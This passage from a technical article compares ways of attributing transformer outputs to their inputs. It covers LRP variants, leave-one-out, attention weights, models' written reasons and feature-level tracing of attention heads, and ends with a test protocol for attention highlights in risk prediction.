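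Attention complicates this because a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and there is no obvious way to divide relevance between the factors of a product. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, gives half to each factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting scores depend on how the multiplication is grouped. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

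An older version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. A study by You and colleagues compared these methods on BERT models that classify film reviews, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDb. The last two columns measure how much less the model's output degrades when one removes the lowest-ranked words first instead of the highest-ranked.

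| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDb | Removal test, SST | Same, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You and colleagues treat leave-one-out as the reference and conclude that both versions of LRP approximate it poorly. But on whole reviews, both versions did about twice as well as leave-one-out in the removal test. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, and leave-one-out undervalues repeated content, so the poor match may be the fault of leave-one-out rather than LRP. Attention rollout did badly both in the removal test and at matching leave-one-out. These results all come from one small, old model.

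In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP on newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. They explained the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, the wrong one it chose and a right one that would have put it back on track. For a risk model, the same method could explain why "high" scored above "low", and evidence for "low" would get a negative attribution score. The method handled prompts averaging more than 12,000 tokens. However, they could find a clear pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and the attribution scores were informative for only some of those.

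*Explainable Self-Attention Modeling for Financial Vulnerability Prediction* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also applied LRP to financial risk. The team trained a small transformer on 1.4 million weekly records of individual bank customers. The input was 24 numbers per record, with no text. The model predicted whether the person received social benefits that week, which the team used as a sign of financial vulnerability. Its AUC was 0.90, but it was much worse at picking out the relatively few recipients (the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.47, where a perfect model would score 1).

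When the model correctly identified recipients, the most relevant features included variable income, irregular payments and unemployment. Age, sex and district mattered little. Xu and colleagues rightly call these results descriptive rather than causal, because unemployment can entitle people to benefits and its relevance may partly reflect benefit rules. They don't report what happens to the predictions when the top features are removed, so the relevance scores remain untested for this model.

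### Words that steer a model's reasoning

Jiang, Lei and colleagues compared attention with leave-one-out on recent models in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026). They let the models reason in writing, then deleted one earlier word at a time. They call a word a pivot word if deleting it changes the model's first choice for the next word. In one case, the model wrote "are not a complete", but deleting an "and" 17 words earlier would have changed "complete" to "significant".

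In Qwen3.5-4B, pivot words received on average 1.7 to 4.1 times as much attention as the average word, depending on the benchmark. Other words received at most 0.75 times the average. So attention tends to be higher on words with influence, but these figures don't show how many of the most-attended words are pivot words, which someone reading a heat map would need to know.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers by suppressing distracting words in the prompt. They set the chosen words' key and value vectors to zero and generated new answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths problems. "Influence" is the leave-one-out effect on the whole response.

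| Suppressed | Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3.5-4B, AQuA | Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | Gemma 3 12B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 65.4 |
| The 5% of tokens with the most attention | 72.6 | 68.9 | 87.2 | 65.0 |
| The word with the most influence | 44.2 | 60.6 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| The most influential word that the model judges irrelevant | 81.2 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 67.3 |

Suppressing the most-attended tokens didn't help, and suppressing the most influential word made performance much worse, probably because that word was often a number the problem needed. The best method used leave-one-out to rank the words by influence, then suppressed the most influential one that the model judged irrelevant. This gained 3.9 points on average, compared with only 1.5 for suppressing a random word that the model judged irrelevant, so the ranking mattered.

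Zeroing a single word chosen by leave-one-out lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K by 28 points, which is evidence that the method finds words the model relied on. Zeroing the top 5% by attention changed almost nothing. Attention did better at finding necessary words in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, where suppressing the top 5% lowered the GSM8K score from 91.6 to 76.1. Whether high attention marks the words a model needs evidently varies from model to model.

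### The model's own reasons

Asking a model to explain itself takes little effort and doesn't require access to its internals. A written explanation can also express things that a heat map can't, such as "the oxygen matters because it suggests severe lung disease".

A model's stated reason can influence its answer only if the model writes the reason first, because the reason is then part of the context. Even then, the model may have relied on something it didn't mention.

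Jiang and colleagues asked the models whether deleting each pivot word would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes, because pivot words are defined by having that effect. The two Qwen models answered no for 31% to 80% of the pivot words, depending on the model and benchmark, and the two Gemma models did so for 11% to 46%. Three of the researchers checked 150 of the words for which Qwen3.5-4B had answered no, and judged 87% of them unnecessary to the reasoning. The model's answers were therefore a better guide to which words should affect its output than to which words did.

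The models also seem to have had no special insight into themselves. When GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the words instead, Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K rose slightly further, from 81.2 to about 83. Knowledge of its own workings should have given Qwen an advantage over outsiders. (The instructions for this second task said that common words are almost always filler, which may have made the judges more alike.)

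These are yes/no answers about single words, many as trivial as "and", so they don't show how often a model gives a false medical reason. Jiang and colleagues summarize earlier studies that tested full explanations. Turpin and others found in 2023 that input formatting can distort a model's stated reasoning, and Arcuschin and others found in 2025 that models write coherent arguments for answers that contradict each other.

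Written reasons and attributions can disagree because they can point to different kinds of sources. *ContextCite* distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads "no emphysema" in a note as "emphysema", nothing in the note supports its statement, but an attribution can still point to the phrase it misread.

When a model's written explanation and an attribution disagree, the attribution isn't always right. Suppose the explanation for the 40% risk in the invented note cites the patient's lung disease. In leave-one-out, deleting either of the two sentences about the lungs lowers the risk by only 3 or 4 points, which seems to refute the explanation. But deleting both lowers it by 25 points, which supports the explanation. A fair test of a written reason therefore deletes every statement of the fact it names.

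### Why a head attends where it does

All the methods so far leave open why an attention head chose one position over another. Researchers at Anthropic began to trace this in 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, first split the vector at each position into features, which are directions that stand for recognizable concepts. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns these features from the model's vectors. The score that a head gives to a position, before the softmax, is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into pairs of features:

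score = (q₁ + q₂ + …) · (k₁ + k₂ + …) = sum of all products qᵢ · kⱼ

The full sum also includes constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. The largest products show which concepts attracted the head's attention. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended. The heads that located option B responded to a "correct answer" feature on 1945. The researchers could change the model's answer by weakening this feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

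In another example, the model confirmed that a banana is yellow. Some heads attended more strongly when the colour fitted the fruit, and others when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it identifies and tests the reason for the attention.

Such tracing can also explain weights that look like nonsense. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a head gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" when it reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

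The same head tends to give the most attention to whatever doesn't belong. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as being in one country, but one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, attention from the country's name was highest on the foreign city. A reader who assumes that high attention means a close connection would wrongly conclude that the foreign city had the closest connection to the country.

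Another head connected the two halves of a year, the parts of a long word, and a line break with the one before it. Its weights mean something different in each case, which is a problem for any method that gives each head a fixed importance, including AT2.

The tracing explains scores, but the weights also depend on how the scores at all positions compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important competition by hand. Part of each vector remains unexplained, and when researchers change a few heads, others may compensate. Most of the evidence comes from selected examples in one model, and none of these is a medical record. Even a complete explanation of why a head attended to "emphysema" would not show how much the word changed the predicted risk.

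### What access and computation each method needs

| Method | Extra computation per text | Access needed | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Little or none | Attention weights | No |
| Leave-one-out | One run per piece | Output probabilities | Yes |
| ContextCite | At least 32 runs | Output probabilities | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ runs for n pieces | Output probabilities | Yes |
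| Gradients | One backward pass | The whole model | Depends on the version |
| AttnLRP | One modified backward pass | The whole model | Yes |
| Feature tracing | Trained autoencoders and manual work | The whole model | Yes, for scores |
| Written reasons | One more response | Text only | In words |

Companies with closed models don't usually expose attention weights or gradients. Leave-one-out and ContextCite still work if the service returns probabilities. If it returns only text, a user can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, but this costs more.

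With an open model, the full set of attention weights is difficult to obtain because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store it. For a 30,000-token record, Llama 3.1 8B computes about 460 billion weights, which would fill more than 900 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights at the final position take up only about 60 megabytes, and software can recompute them with little computation, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did for AT2.

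In some recent models, most layers have no softmax attention weights. This is true of 24 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-4B, so a heat map of attention weights doesn't show what those layers move between positions. Methods that remove text work on such models without any change.

### A test protocol for attention highlights

Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. A team that wants to show attention highlights to users could test them on about 200 records as follows:

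1. Fix the method in advance, including the heads, the layers, the treatment of attention sinks and the number of highlighted phrases. Use records that played no part in these choices.
2. For each record, prepare 20 random sets of phrases of the same length as the highlights. Add two simple baselines, such as the first phrases in the record and the phrases that a model based on word counts considers most important.
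3. Delete the highlighted phrases, along with any repetitions of the same facts, and measure how much the prediction changes. Do the same for every other set. Highlights no better than random ones would beat all 20 random sets in only about one record in 21.
4. Delete each highlighted phrase separately to see whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, and show the two directions in different colours.
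5. Shuffle the sections of the record and run the model again. The highlights should move with the facts instead of staying at the same positions.
6. Check in outcome data from other patients whether people with the highlighted features fall ill more often, and adjust for confounders before claiming that a feature matters for its own sake.

With ten highlighted phrases per record, the first five steps take about 35 runs per record, or 7,000 in all, compared with the 64,000 needed to train AT2. If the highlights pass these steps but the team has no outcome data, it can call them "phrases that changed the prediction" but not "risk factors".
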